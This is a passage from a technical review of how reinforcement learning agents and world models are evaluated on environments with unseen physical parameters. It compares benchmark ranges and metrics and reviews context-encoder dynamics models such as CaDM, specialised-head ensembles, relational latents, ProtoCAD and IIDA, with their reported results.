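Early papers on generalisation mostly used their own tasks and protocols, which made their results hard to compare. Packer, Gao and colleagues proposed a shared suite of six simulated tasks in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In four of them, the agent balances a pole on a cart (CartPole), drives a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), swings up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) or holds a pendulum upright (Pendulum). In the other two, a robot learns to walk on two legs (HalfCheetah) or hop on one (Hopper). Two or three physical parameters vary in each task, and the agent never observes their values.

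Each task has three versions. In version D, every parameter keeps its default value. In R, each episode draws every parameter from an interval around the default. In E, each episode draws them from two other intervals, one below R's and one above it. For example, the friction of HalfCheetah's joints is 0.8 in D, between 0.5 and 1.1 in R, and either between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4 in E.

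Packer and colleagues trained agents on each version, tested them on all three, and reduced the nine success rates to three scores. The default score comes from training and testing on D, and the interpolation score from training and testing on R. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three rates: trained on D and tested on R, trained on D and tested on E, and trained on R and tested on E. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so one very low rate reduces it much more than it reduces an ordinary mean. For example, rates of 90%, 60% and 10% have an ordinary mean of 53% but a geometric mean of 38%.

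In E, every parameter lies outside its interval in R, so the tests omit environments in which only some parameters do. If each of three parameters can be low, medium or high, there are 27 kinds of environment. R covers the one with every parameter medium, and E covers the eight with every parameter low or high. The other 18 never occur.

The study compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed for generalisation. EPOpt trains on the tenth of episodes with the lowest return, to make the policy robust. RL² uses a recurrent network that receives past states, actions and rewards, so that the policy can adapt. The standard algorithms mostly did better. Averaged over the six tasks, A2C scored 76.6% on interpolation and 63.7% on extrapolation, and PPO scored 70.6% and 48.4%. RL² built on A2C scored 46.3% and 33.5%, but it scored only 45.8% even on the default environments,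 so the result shows that RL² was hard to train and is little evidence of whether adaptation helps. EPOpt improved PPO's scores to 85.2% and 59.3%, but with A2C it mostly failed to learn anything.

Lee and colleagues assembled a similar suite for world models, with CartPole, Pendulum and four simulated robots. It has "moderate" and "extreme" tests, both wholly outside the training range. For example, HalfCheetah's body mass and joint damping are multiplied by factors of 0.75 to 1.25 in training, by 0.4, 0.5, 1.5 or 1.6 in the moderate tests, and by 0.2, 0.3, 1.7 or 1.8 in the extreme tests. For the four-legged Ant robot, the published table lists factors of 0.20 to 0.40 as moderate and 0.40 to 0.60 as extreme. These two columns are probably swapped, because the "extreme" factors are closer to the training range of 0.85 to 1.0.

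### Inside the training range, outside it, and partly outside

Kirk and colleagues' survey turned these practices into a general scheme. An evaluation protocol specifies the training contexts, the test contexts, any limits on how the learner may sample the training contexts, and how much experience it may collect. When an environment generates each level from a random seed, experimenters can choose only how many seeds to train on, because a seed gives no direct control over properties such as friction. They can set a separate range for each parameter if the environment has adjustable ones.

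Suppose an agent trains on values of gravity and friction drawn independently, each from its own interval. The training contexts then fill a rectangle. A test context inside the rectangle tests interpolation, and one outside it tests extrapolation along one parameter or both. Papers on Dreamer agents usually use "extrapolation" only when both parameters lie outside their training ranges. If only one does, Röder and colleagues call the test "mixed" and Prasanna and colleagues call it "inter+extrapolation".

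Mixed tests differ from what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, in which the agent has seen each parameter value in training but not the combination. In their example, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction at 1. A test with both at 0.5 then combines two values that the agent has met separately. This example does not quite fit the survey's formal definition, which places combinatorial interpolation inside the convex hull of the training contexts, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Here the hull is a triangle that excludes the point (0.5, 0.5). The example better matches the common usage, in which each parameter stays within its training range.

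Kirk and colleagues also rank the tests by difficulty. The easiest should be interpolation along a parameter with a natural order, such as mass, followed by new combinations of unordered values, extrapolation along an ordered parameter, and finally an entirely new unordered value, such as a kind of motor failure that never occurred in training. They see no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate without prior knowledge or adaptation during the test.

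### CARL and the ranges built on it

CARL (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) is the most widely used source of adjustable environments in this literature. It is built from existing tasks in classic control, physics simulation, games and RNA design. Each task has context parameters, and the researcher specifies a distribution for each one and decides whether the agent observes the values. In one physics simulation, for example, a four-legged robot can run on ground with the friction of grass, concrete or ice. Other parameters, such as the distance to a target, change the goal, so a test on CARL does not necessarily test generalisation to new dynamics.

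*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives the main argument for this design. In most earlier benchmarks, researchers did not know or could not control the amount of variation, so they could report only an average test score. With explicit distributions, they can measure how far test conditions can move from the training range before performance starts to fall. A 2009 helicopter simulator with adjustable wind is an earlier example of the idea.

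Most later tests on CARL vary gravity together with one other parameter. Gravity ranges from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² in training (0.5 to 1.5 times Earth's gravity) and from 0.98 to 19.6 m/s² in testing.

| Suite | Task and parameter | Training range | Test values outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packer and colleagues | Pendulum, length | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.5 |
| Lee and colleagues | Pendulum, length | 0.75 to 1.25 | moderate: 0.5, 0.7, 1.3, 1.5; extreme: 0.2, 0.4, 1.6, 1.8 |
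| Prasanna and colleagues | CartPole, gravity | 4.9 to 14.7 | 0.98 to 3.92 and 15.68 to 19.6 |
| Prasanna and colleagues | CartPole, pole length | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Röder and colleagues | Ball-in-Cup, string length | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.03 to 0.15 and 0.45 to 0.6 |
| Röder and colleagues | Walker, motor strength | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2.0 |

In Ball-in-Cup the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, and in Walker it controls a two-legged robot. Both groups run each task with the physical state as input ("featurised") and again with camera images. Some of Prasanna and colleagues' agents also receive the true context, but Röder and colleagues' own agents have to infer it.

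Mráz and Biedenkapp ran their changing schedules on DynamicCARLEnv, their 2026 extension of CARL, and reported separate results below, inside and above the training range. Most of the visual world models of 2026 come with their own test environments.

### Errors in prediction

To test a world model by itself, researchers record episodes in a test context. They give the model the state at some time t and the next k recorded actions, and let it feed its own predictions back in. The k-step prediction error compares the last prediction ŝ with the recorded state s:

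E_k = average over t of ‖ŝ_{t+k} − s_{t+k}‖².

Measured error depends heavily on the prediction horizon k. The model that averaged over light and heavy carts was wrong by 0.375 m/s after one push and by 7.5 m/s after twenty. Lee and colleagues gave their models ten past transitions and had them predict the next 20 steps. The models without a separate context encoder were inaccurate mainly at the later steps.

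A state usually mixes metres, radians and speeds, so the variable with the largest numbers dominates a plain sum of squared errors. The usual fix is to divide each variable by its standard deviation, but this does not correct for how the amount of movement depends on the context. For example, a 10 N push lasting 0.1 s changes the speed of a 1 kg cart by 1.0 m/s, but that of an 8 kg cart by only 0.125 m/s. A model that always predicts no change in speed is wrong by exactly these amounts. If the training range includes 1 kg but not 8 kg, the model's error is eight times smaller outside that range, although it has learned nothing. A fair comparison therefore needs a reference error in each context, such as that of the no-change prediction or of a model trained on that context alone.

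### Return, success and the generalisation gap

The basic measure for an agent is its average return over test episodes. Returns are hard to compare between contexts, because the context can alter the reward as well as the behaviour. Packer and colleagues give the example of a robot with a slightly heavier torso, which uses more energy and so gets a lower return even if it walks just as far. They instead counted successes, such as keeping a pole up for at least 195 of 200 steps or walking 20 metres. This measure is coarser, since a robot that falls after 19 metres counts the same as one that falls at once.

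When a planner uses a world model, the corresponding measure is planning success, the share of test episodes in which the planner reaches the goal within a step limit. This measure depends on the planner as well as the model. For their robots, Lee and colleagues searched 30 steps ahead with 200 candidate action sequences. A shorter or narrower search would have produced different returns from the same models.

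The generalisation gap is the return on the training contexts minus the return on the test contexts. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement, since a random policy has a gap close to zero. In Lee and colleagues' results, one method with gradient updates at test time barely learned HalfCheetah, scoring 117 in training and −44 on the moderate tests, a gap of 161. Their own best method performed far better, scoring 8,264 and 7,087, but its gap of 1,177 was about seven times as large. The gap also combines the agent's failure to adapt with the greater difficulty of some contexts, where even a perfect agent would earn less.

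The expert-normalised score removes most of the difference in difficulty by placing each return between two references from the same context:

score = (agent − random) / (expert − random).

If a random policy gets a return of 50, an expert trained on the test context gets 950 and the agent gets 410, the agent's normalised score is (410 − 50)/(950 − 50) = 0.4. A score of 0 matches the random policy, and 1 matches the expert.

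The normalised score depends on the quality of the expert. Prasanna and colleagues used the best of five Dreamer agents trained on a single context. They did not train an expert for every test context, so where one was missing they used the expert from the nearest context that had one. Their experts also learned from the physical state, even when the agent under test received images, so a low score on images can reflect the difficulty of working from images as well as that of new dynamics. When the expert and the random policy earn almost the same return, the denominator is small and noise can change the score greatly. If the random policy earns 50 and the expert earns 60, a difference of five points in the agent's return changes its score by 0.5.

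### Averages over runs and contexts

The same reinforcement learning algorithm may succeed with one random seed and fail with another, and studies typically have only five or ten runs per method. Many papers therefore follow *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) and report the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores. For example, the eight scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.95 and 1.0 have a mean of 0.45. The IQM leaves out the two lowest and the two highest and averages the rest, which gives 0.375.

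The interquartile mean (IQM) discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. This is sensible when the extremes come from lucky and unlucky seeds, but risky when they come from different contexts, because the lowest quarter may then be the scores on the hardest physics. Suppose ten runs of an agent are each tested under four gravities, and every run scores 1.0 on three of them and 0 on the fourth. The ten lowest of the 40 scores are the ten failures, so the IQM discards them all and is 1.0, while the mean is 0.75.

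Two papers can both report "IQM" but compute different quantities, and this difference gets little notice. Prasanna and colleagues pool scores across contexts and runs before trimming, as in the example. For their main results, Mráz and Biedenkapp first average each run over all its contexts and then take the IQM of the runs, so no context can drop out. Their method would give 0.75 in the example.

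The probability of improvement is the chance that a randomly chosen run of method X beats a randomly chosen run of method Y. If X's runs score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and Y's score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, X wins five of the nine possible pairings, so the probability is 0.56. A value of 0.5 means neither method has an advantage. The measure ignores the size of a win, so a method that is always better by a thousandth scores 1. For this reason, papers often report it with the IQM.

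Percentage gains can also be misleading when the baseline score is low. The largest gain that Röder and colleagues report over Dreamer trained with domain randomisation is 96.4%, on image-based Ball-in-Cup with parameters outside the training range, in a score that pools tests with one varied parameter and tests with two. The IQM rose from about 0.14 to 0.27, so the agents still mostly failed, while all the methods they compared scored above 0.9 inside the training range.

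### Tests that do not need context

Optimal behaviour across contexts generally requires information about the context, as Benjamins and colleagues argue in *Contextualize Me*, but some popular tests are exceptions. Prasanna and colleagues trained a Dreamer agent on CartPole with gravity fixed at 9.8 and tested it on gravities from 0.98 to 19.6. With the physical state as input, it scored 1.000, the maximum, both inside and outside the range over which other agents had trained, so no method could score higher by using context.

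Lee and colleagues found a similar ceiling on CartPole. PPO, without any information about the context, averaged 199.1 out of 200 on their moderate tests and 187.8 on the extreme ones, while a standard world model with a planner scored 124.7 and 105.9. The comparison is not quite fair, since PPO had 500,000 steps of experience and the world models had at most 40,000. But it does show that one fixed policy can balance nearly all these poles, so the planner failed because its predictions were wrong, not because each pole needed different behaviour.

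Prasanna and colleagues trained agents on a single pole length and tested them outside the range used for the other agents. The agent that received the physical state scored 0.995, while the agent that received images scored 0.059. The physics was the same in both tests, so most of the loss probably comes from the unfamiliar appearance of a very short or very long pole. Gravity is invisible in a still image, and the image-based agent trained at one gravity scored 0.938 outside the range. With image input, the pole-length test therefore measures visual generalisation at least as much as generalisation to new dynamics.

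A test cannot reveal a benefit from context if either of two simple controls matches the expert. One control is an agent trained on a single context, and the other is an agent trained on many contexts without access to their values. Walker is a better test by this standard. With state inputs, the agent trained at one gravity scored 0.56 on gravities outside the training range, and training on varied gravities raised this to 0.76, which leaves room for a better method.

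### Ranges chosen by hand

Packer and colleagues say they set their ranges by hand so that a policy trained on D would do poorly in R and fail in E. The drop in scores from one version to the next therefore partly results from this choice, and it cannot be used to estimate how far reinforcement learning generalises outside these tests.

The words "moderate" and "extreme" have no fixed meaning either. Lee and colleagues' moderate pendulum lengths, 0.5 to 0.7 and 1.3 to 1.5, would all count as extreme under Packer and colleagues' definition. Lee and colleagues trained on CartPole pole lengths of 0.40 to 0.60, so a length of 0.70 is unseen in their tests. Packer and colleagues trained on lengths of 0.25 to 0.75, which include 0.70, and Prasanna and colleagues' training range also includes it.

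The choice of test points within a study affects how much each condition counts towards the average score. When Prasanna and colleagues varied gravity alone, they tested nine values outside the training range, three below it and six above, so strong gravity counts twice as much as weak gravity in a simple average. Mráz and Biedenkapp chose to vary pole length in CartPole partly because both very short and very long poles are hard, whereas typically only one extreme of gravity or push force is hard. They scored the two sides separately and found that policies trained with fixed contexts often lost performance on long poles halfway through training while maintaining it elsewhere, which an average would have hidden.

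Distance from the training range is hard to define when two parameters act together. How fast a pole tips over depends on gravity divided by length, and this ratio runs from about 6.5 to 42 in the training ranges of Prasanna and colleagues. A pole of length 1.0 under a gravity of 19.6 counts as extrapolation in both parameters, yet its ratio is 19.6, the same as in the default environment. Each push does turn this pole only half as much. Under the same gravity, a pole of length 0.1 has a ratio of 196. An average over extrapolation settings combines these two cases.

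### Few parameters, and scores that do not carry over

The suites vary one to three parameters at a time, whereas Peng and colleagues randomised 95 for a real robot arm. One reason is that testing every combination takes too many episodes as parameters are added. With 14 test values per parameter and 50 episodes per combination, two parameters need 9,800 episodes per trained agent, and four need about 1.9 million. Sampling parameters at random avoids the grid, and Packer and colleagues used 1,000 test episodes with newly sampled parameters in each. But a random sample of that size gives an average and only a rough idea of which parameter values make the policy fail.

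Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on tasks with the same name, because the papers use different training ranges, inputs, reward functions and reference experts. For Walker, Prasanna and colleagues list a default motor strength of 0.5, while Röder and colleagues list 1.0. One of the figures may be a misprint, but if both are correct, an agent trained on "the default" would learn something different in each paper.

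The amount of training matters as much as any of these. Prasanna and colleagues evaluated agents on Walker after 100,000 and 500,000 steps. The score outside the training range rose from 0.55 to 0.76 for an agent trained on varied gravities that it could not observe. The ranking of two ways of giving Dreamer the true gravity also reversed. Adding gravity to the observation scored slightly higher than the other method at 100,000 steps (0.684 against 0.661) but lower at 500,000 (0.769 against 0.806), although these differences are small enough to be noise.

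Papers also differ over which version of an agent to test. Lee and colleagues kept the model with the highest return during training. Mráz and Biedenkapp tested the agent at the end of training, arguing that choosing the best checkpoint by test score requires knowledge a practitioner would lack. Their driving policies that observed the context learned the task and then forgot it, so testing their best checkpoint would have made them look competent.

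### Context that changes during a test

In every suite described here, the test context stays fixed throughout each episode. Biedenkapp (2026), one of CARL's creators, argues in *Contextual Intelligence*, a position paper without experiments, that this convention holds the field back. The paper distinguishes "allogenic" context, which the environment imposes (gravity, payload, terrain), from "autogenic" context, which arises from the agent's own behaviour (battery charge, motor wear, a goal set by its own planner).

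The two kinds tend to change at different rates. When a robot steps off a pavement onto grass, the friction changes abruptly and then stays the same for a long time, while the robot's battery drains a little with every movement. Biedenkapp also wants benchmarks to include abstract contexts, such as a player's role in a team, a limited energy budget, or traffic rules that change at a national border.

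Current tests would not show how abrupt changes in dynamics increase the share of time a method acts before recognising its surroundings. Suppose a method needs 50 transitions to recognise a surface. In a test of 1,000 steps on one surface, it acts without having recognised the surface for 5% of the time. If the surface changes every 100 steps, that share rises to half.

The case for autogenic context is weaker. Hallak et al. and Kirk et al. define context as fixed within an episode, so under their definitions battery charge is part of the state and an ordinary MDP already covers it. Biedenkapp concedes that autogenic context is further removed from the original notion, and the paper gives no test in which treating battery charge as context would work better than adding it to the state. Among abstract contexts, a speed limit usually changes the reward or the permitted actions but not how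 the car responds to the accelerator, so it falls outside the study of dynamics. A team role has no numerical range, so the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation does not apply to it.

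## Inferring the dynamics from recent transitions

The cart's equation of motion is known, so a few pushes are enough to work out its mass. A running robot with many joints has no formula this simple, and the designer may not know which property of the robot or the ground has changed. From 2020 onwards, several groups therefore trained a neural network, the context encoder, to estimate the dynamics. The encoder turns a history of transitions into a vector, the context latent, which the world model takes as an extra input. This method doesn't require the true mass or friction, either in training or afterwards.

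Doshi-Velez and Konidaris estimated hidden dynamics from experience in 2013, but their method had to fit the unknown parameters again for each test pendulum. A trained encoder needs only one forward pass, so a robot can update its estimate at every step.

### How the context-aware dynamics model works

Lee and colleagues built their context-aware dynamics model (CaDM) from two networks, one that estimates the current dynamics and one that predicts the next state. They suspected that earlier adaptive models did poorly because a single network had to do both.

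At time t the encoder g receives the last K transitions, with K set to 5 or 10. Each transition consists of the action a_i and the change in the state, Δs_i = s_{i+1} − s_i:

z_t = g(Δs_{t−K}, a_{t−K}, …, Δs_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

Using changes instead of raw states improved the results, probably because the change contains the effect of the action, while the raw state mostly describes where the robot is. The encoder is a plain feedforward network with three hidden layers, and z_t is a list of ten numbers.

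Two models share this latent. The forward model f(s' | s, a, z) predicts the next state, and the backward model b(s | s', a, z) reconstructs the previous state from the next one and the action. Training minimises

L = L_forward + β L_backward, where

L_forward = −(1/M) Σ log f(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, z_t),

L_backward = −(1/M) Σ log b(s_i | s_{i+1}, a_i, z_t).

Both sums run over the M transitions from time t onwards, with M equal to 5 or 10, and β is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. In the simplest version of the model, each logarithm amounts to a squared error. Every term starts from a recorded state rather than the model's last prediction, so errors do not accumulate during training, but all M terms use the same latent z_t.

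Training runs for 20 rounds. In each round the agent collects ten episodes by planning, with physical parameters drawn from the training range, and then all the networks train together. At test time the weights stay fixed. At each step the encoder computes a new z from the latest real transitions, and the planner scores candidate action sequences with the forward model. The backward model is used only in training. The planner is the cross-entropy method, except on CartPole and Pendulum, where it takes the best of 1,000 random sequences.

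### Why the loss should push the latent towards the dynamics

A model without context can do no better than average over the contexts that fit the current state and action. With a history τ as an extra input, the best prediction under squared error becomes

f*(s, a, τ) = Σ_c p(c | s, a, τ) f_c(s, a).

A forward model given recent transitions still predicts an average over possible contexts, but the history changes the weights. If the state is complete, the next state depends only on the state s, action a and context c, so the history can improve the prediction only through what it reveals about c. Minimising the forward loss therefore trains the encoder to pass on evidence about the dynamics.

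A one-step prediction loss does not penalise the encoder for passing on information other than the dynamics. For example, the latent could describe the phase of a robot's stride, which might help the forward network predict the next state. Reusing z_t for M transitions makes this information less useful, because the phase changes within a few timesteps while the robot's mass stays the same.

The backward term relies on the same unknown quantity. A push changes an object's speed by an amount that depends on its mass, which the forward model has to add and the backward model has to subtract. A latent that contains the mass helps both models, whereas a correction that happens to suit the forward model may be useless to the backward one. Lee and colleagues hoped that this would keep the latent from fitting only the forward dynamics seen in training. The argument is weaker where motion cannot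 be reversed. Once a sliding box has come to rest, many earlier speeds are consistent with its final state, and the backward model has to average over them however good the latent is.

In an ablation on HalfCheetah, Lee and colleagues compared versions trained with the one-step forward loss, the multi-step forward loss and the full loss. The full loss gave the highest return in the extreme test range.

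### What the latent added

Lee and colleagues used six tasks, with five training runs for each method. They added CaDM to a single network and to PE-TS, an ensemble of five networks that each predict a probability distribution. The table gives the ensemble's average returns in the two unseen ranges.

| Task | Moderate: ensemble | Moderate: with CaDM | Extreme: ensemble | Extreme: with CaDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
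| CartPole | 171.3 | 187.3 | 142.9 | 149.4 |
| Pendulum | −985.7 | −705.5 | −1221.1 | −1098.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2019.6 | 7087.2 | 1422.3 | 4661.8 |
| Ant | 1075.1 | 2121.0 | 856.6 | 1200.7 |
| CrippledHalfCheetah | 1916.5 | 2618.7 | 1227.6 | 1294.2 |
| SlimHumanoid | 758.6 | 903.7 | 810.4 | 814.5 |

The average rose in every row, but by very different amounts. On HalfCheetah the return in the moderate range more than tripled. Part of this gain is unrelated to unseen dynamics, since the return in the training range also rose, from 4347.1 to 8264.0. A model that cannot distinguish light robots from heavy ones also performs worse in training. Even so, the ensemble kept only 46% of its training return in the moderate range, while the version with CaDM kept 86%.

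In the extreme range, the latent improved the score on CrippledHalfCheetah by only 67 points, well below the standard deviation of 214.9 across runs. One of the robot's actuators fails in this task, and the latents of failures seen in training may contain little information about how the robot moves after a new one. On SlimHumanoid, a walking robot, the gain in the extreme range was four points.

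Combining context with an ensemble brought a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. On HalfCheetah in the moderate range, a single network scored 1026.7. Adding CaDM raised this to 1556.1, replacing the network with an ensemble raised it to 2019.6, and doing both raised it to 7087.2. The planner exploits any error in the model, so removing one source of error may bring little benefit while another remains.

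A simpler way to use the history is to feed the past transitions straight into the prediction network. This "stacked" model did worse than the same network without history on five of the six tasks, in the training range and in both test ranges. On Pendulum its training return was −1158.7, against −419.2 without history. Lee and colleagues conclude that separating the encoder from the prediction helps. However, the stacked model was an ordinary one-step model with a longer input. It lacked the multi-step and backward losses as well as the separate encoder, so the comparison does not show which of these mattered. GrBAL, which adapts a network's weights during the test, and ReBAL, which adapts its recurrent state, mostly did worse than the stacked model.

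Prediction errors follow a similar pattern. When Lee and colleagues changed the mass of HalfCheetah, the ensemble's error grew quickly outside the training range, while the error with CaDM grew much less. On CartPole, widening the training range improved the single network with CaDM but not the one without it, perhaps because only a model with context can make use of more varied data. Returns with CaDM still fell as the test dynamics moved away from the training range.

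### The same latent as an input to a policy

A policy that does no planning can also use the latent. Lee and colleagues gave z to a PPO agent as an extra input and compared this agent with others that used different kinds of context. One of these, environment probing, first uses a separate policy to collect data in the new environment, then turns that data into an input for the main policy. Another learns its context variable through the reward.

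On the four simulated robots, PPO with the CaDM latent had the highest average return in both unseen ranges, though results varied widely between runs. On HalfCheetah in the moderate range, it scored 1224.2 (standard deviation 630.0), against 807.7 (standard deviation 553.6) for plain PPO. On CartPole there was almost no room for improvement. On Pendulum, environment probing did clearly better than the CaDM latent in the extreme range, scoring −256.7 (standard deviation 26.4) against −426.4 (standard deviation 227.0), but it did worse in the moderate range, scoring −374.3 against −279.8.

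The planner did better than the policy on HalfCheetah but worse on SlimHumanoid. PPO trained on 5 million steps and the planner's models on about 200,000, yet the planner with the ensemble and CaDM outperformed PPO on HalfCheetah in the moderate range, reaching 7087.2. On SlimHumanoid, PPO reached 4975.7 and the best planner 1228.9.

### Few training environments and specialised heads

Some of the same researchers soon found that CaDM did not consistently beat the plain ensemble, in *Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2020). They attributed this to the difficulty of learning a context from a small, discrete set of training environments. They trained on HalfCheetah with four masses, from 0.25 to 2.5 times the normal value, whereas the original tests had 25 combinations of mass and damping. The number of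 environments cannot be the only cause, because CaDM had roughly doubled the return on Ant with four training values. Those values lay close together, between 0.85 and 1.0, while the four HalfCheetah masses were far apart.

When the environments differ greatly, their outcomes form separate clusters. Seo and colleagues illustrate this with an ant robot that has one disabled leg. The same action from the same starting position moves the robot to one of several distinct places, depending on which leg is disabled. A prediction between these clusters matches none of the outcomes.

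Their model has a shared network followed by H separate output layers, called heads. For each training trajectory the method measures the error of every head over M transitions and updates only the best one:

L = min over h of [ −(1/M) Σ log f_h(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, z) ].

A head that is slightly better at predicting heavy robots is trained on their data, which improves it further, so it receives their data again next time. The heads therefore specialise without any labels. For the first three of ten training rounds, all the heads train on all the data so that each can make sensible predictions before specialisation begins. The model also keeps CaDM's encoder and auxiliary losses.

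The minimum over heads has to be taken over many transitions from one trajectory, because several heads often fit a single transition about equally well. When Seo and colleagues assigned single transitions on Hopper, the data for each of the five masses was split between the heads in nearly the same proportions, roughly 50%, 28% and 22%. With ten transitions, drawn at random from the trajectory to break the correlation between neighbouring steps, the heads specialised much more clearly. For the pendulum, one head received all the data for length 0.5, another received all the data for length 0.75, and the third received about 90% of the data for length 1.0 and nearly all of it for length 1.25. The split was less clear on HalfCheetah, where one head received most of the data for mass 2.5 and a quarter of the data for mass 0.5.

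At test time, the agent computes each head's squared error over the last ten transitions and plans with the head that has the lowest error. In an environment outside the training range, this amounts to picking the most similar group of training environments, while the latent makes finer adjustments within the head.

Averaged over three runs, the method's return was 19,280 on HalfCheetah with unseen masses, compared with 2,224 for the plain ensemble. On the ant with a newly disabled leg, its return was 3.5 times CaDM's. In further tests on HalfCheetah, adding heads to the ensemble without the specialising loss did not help, and averaging the heads' predictions instead of choosing one lost much of the gain. Without the encoder, the return fell steeply but stayed above the ensemble's.

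Three heads worked best on HalfCheetah. With more heads, similar environments ended up in different heads and each head had less data. Seo and colleagues chose the number by looking at how cleanly the training trajectories divided. This is harder to do when the dynamics vary continuously and have no natural groups.

### Latents that describe more than the dynamics

Guo, Gong and Tao (2022), in *A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out to fix a problem that the prediction loss leaves unsolved. The latent should be the same throughout an environment, since the dynamics are, but an encoder trained on prediction also captures details of the particular states and actions in its window. When they plotted CaDM's latents for the pendulum, different environments did not form clear clusters. They also wanted a single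 prediction function, so that the agent would not have to choose a head at test time.

Their remedy adds a small network, the relational head, that takes two latents and estimates the probability that they match. Pairs from the same trajectory are labelled as matches and all other pairs as mismatches. Training the encoder on both this task and prediction pulls the latents from each trajectory together, so they tend to lose details that change within the trajectory.

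But two trajectories may come from the same environment, and this rule would push their latents apart. Without labels, the method has to work out which trajectories share their dynamics. It takes a batch of N states and actions, predicts the next states once with latent z_j and once with z_k, and averages the difference:

d(z_j, z_k) = (1/N) Σ | f(s_i, a_i, z_j) − f(s_i, a_i, z_k) |,

w = exp(−d / β).

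This β is a new constant, set to 0.6, and the method scales d by its spread within the batch before computing w. If the two latents lead to identical predictions, d is 0 and w is 1, so the pair counts fully as a match. At d = 0.6, w is 0.37, so the pair counts as 37% match and 63% mismatch. Guo and colleagues derive d from causal inference, as the direct effect that changing z has on the next state when the state and action are held fixed. But d measures this effect in the learned model rather than in the world, so it carries little information early in training, when the model makes little use of z.

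Guo and colleagues tested the three methods on Lee and colleagues' tasks, with Hopper in place of CartPole. The last three columns of the table show the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well groups of similar latents match the true environments. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping.

| Task | Return: CaDM | Return: specialised heads | Return: relational | Grouping: CaDM | Grouping: specialised heads | Grouping: relational |
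|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −714 | −691 | −588 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | 845 | 999 | 1,057 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,877 | 9,040 | 10,859 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| CrippledHalfCheetah | 3,656 | 3,999 | 4,819 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| SlimHumanoid | 859 | 2,099 | 2,433 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The relational method had the highest return on every task, including Ant, where it scored 3,298 against 1,660 for CaDM and 2,995 for the specialised heads. The comparison with CaDM is not entirely like for like, because CaDM's scores on HalfCheetah, Ant and SlimHumanoid probably come from Lee and colleagues' paper and not from a new run. Each is within about two points of the average of the moderate and extreme scores published there. The relational method was also run ten times, but the specialised heads only three.

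Clean grouping probably does not explain the returns. On Hopper and SlimHumanoid, no method's latents matched the environments much better than chance, yet the relational method still got higher returns. The method with specialised heads had the worst-matching latents, but its returns were higher than CaDM's everywhere. Guo and colleagues explain that the heads themselves separate the environments, so the latents do not have to. On Pendulum, where the grouping was nearly perfect, the return did improve, and the prediction error on unseen environments fell from 0.0160 with CaDM to 0.0030.

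On HalfCheetah, more accurate prediction again did not bring better control. The specialised heads had a larger average error on unseen environments than CaDM (1.01 against 0.62) but a much higher return. Their error varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.62, that one bad run may explain the larger average.

### From physical states to images

All these methods take the physical state as input. With camera images, thousands of pixels change from one frame to the next, and planning directly in images is impractical. *Prototypical Context-Aware Dynamics Generalization for High-Dimensional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces ProtoCAD, which adds context to Dreamer, whose recurrent state already summarises past images and actions.

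A linear layer turns the recurrent state at each step into a vector u, which the method compares with a set of learned vectors c_1, …, c_K called prototypes. Each prototype represents a typical situation. Its weight w_k grows with its similarity to u, so the weighted average e = Σ w_k c_k blends the situations that the current history resembles. The policy receives the recurrent state together with u and e.

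Because the context stays the same during an episode, the training loss requires the prototype weights in one half of each recorded sequence to predict those in the other half. The two halves come from differently shifted copies of the images, so the weights should not depend on exact pixel positions either. Like the multi-step loss in CaDM, this loss favours persistent information over changing information.

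Wang and colleagues trained agents on eight visual control tasks and tested them with unseen masses or damping, using five runs per task. Averaged over the tasks, ProtoCAD's return was 13.2% higher than Dreamer's. The largest gain in points was on a task of spinning an object with a finger, where ProtoCAD scored 585.0 and Dreamer 453.0. On Cheetah Run, ProtoCAD scored 537.9 and Dreamer 450.9, but a version of Dreamer with a simpler context loss scored 528.0, so most of that gain did not require the full ProtoCAD design. Over all eight tasks, the simpler version beat Dreamer by about 4.5%. DrQ, which has no world model, did better than ProtoCAD on Walker Walk, scoring 927.1 against 858.5.

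ProtoCAD also beat a newer version of Dreamer on the standard tasks, where the dynamics do not vary. Some of its advantage must therefore come from a better representation of images in general, and the results do not show how much comes from inferring the dynamics.

### Unordered transitions and a single loss

CaDM's encoder receives only the last few steps of the current episode. *Context is Everything* (Evans, Thankaraj and Pinto, 2022) removes this restriction and most of CaDM's other components. Its method, IIDA, uses as context a set of complete transitions (s, a, s') from the same environment, in any order and from any time. An encoder processes the transitions and combines them into a vector of eight numbers, using averaging, an LSTM or a transformer. A second network uses that vector to predict the outcome of a separate state and action. Both networks train only on the prediction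 error.

An unordered set suits tasks in which each trial is a single event, such as sliding an object across a table. It also lets a robot keep adding transitions to the context as it collects them. The averaging version, trained with four context slides on a real robot, had an error of 4.5 × 10⁻³ when given two slides and 3.8 × 10⁻³ when given sixteen.

The table shows the mean squared prediction error in environments with unseen parameters. For comparison, Evans and colleagues trained one network without context and one that received the true physical parameters.

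| Environment (unit of error) | No context | True parameters | Averaging | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puck (10⁻⁴) | 18.64 | 3.90 | 4.42 | 2.78 | 8.43 |
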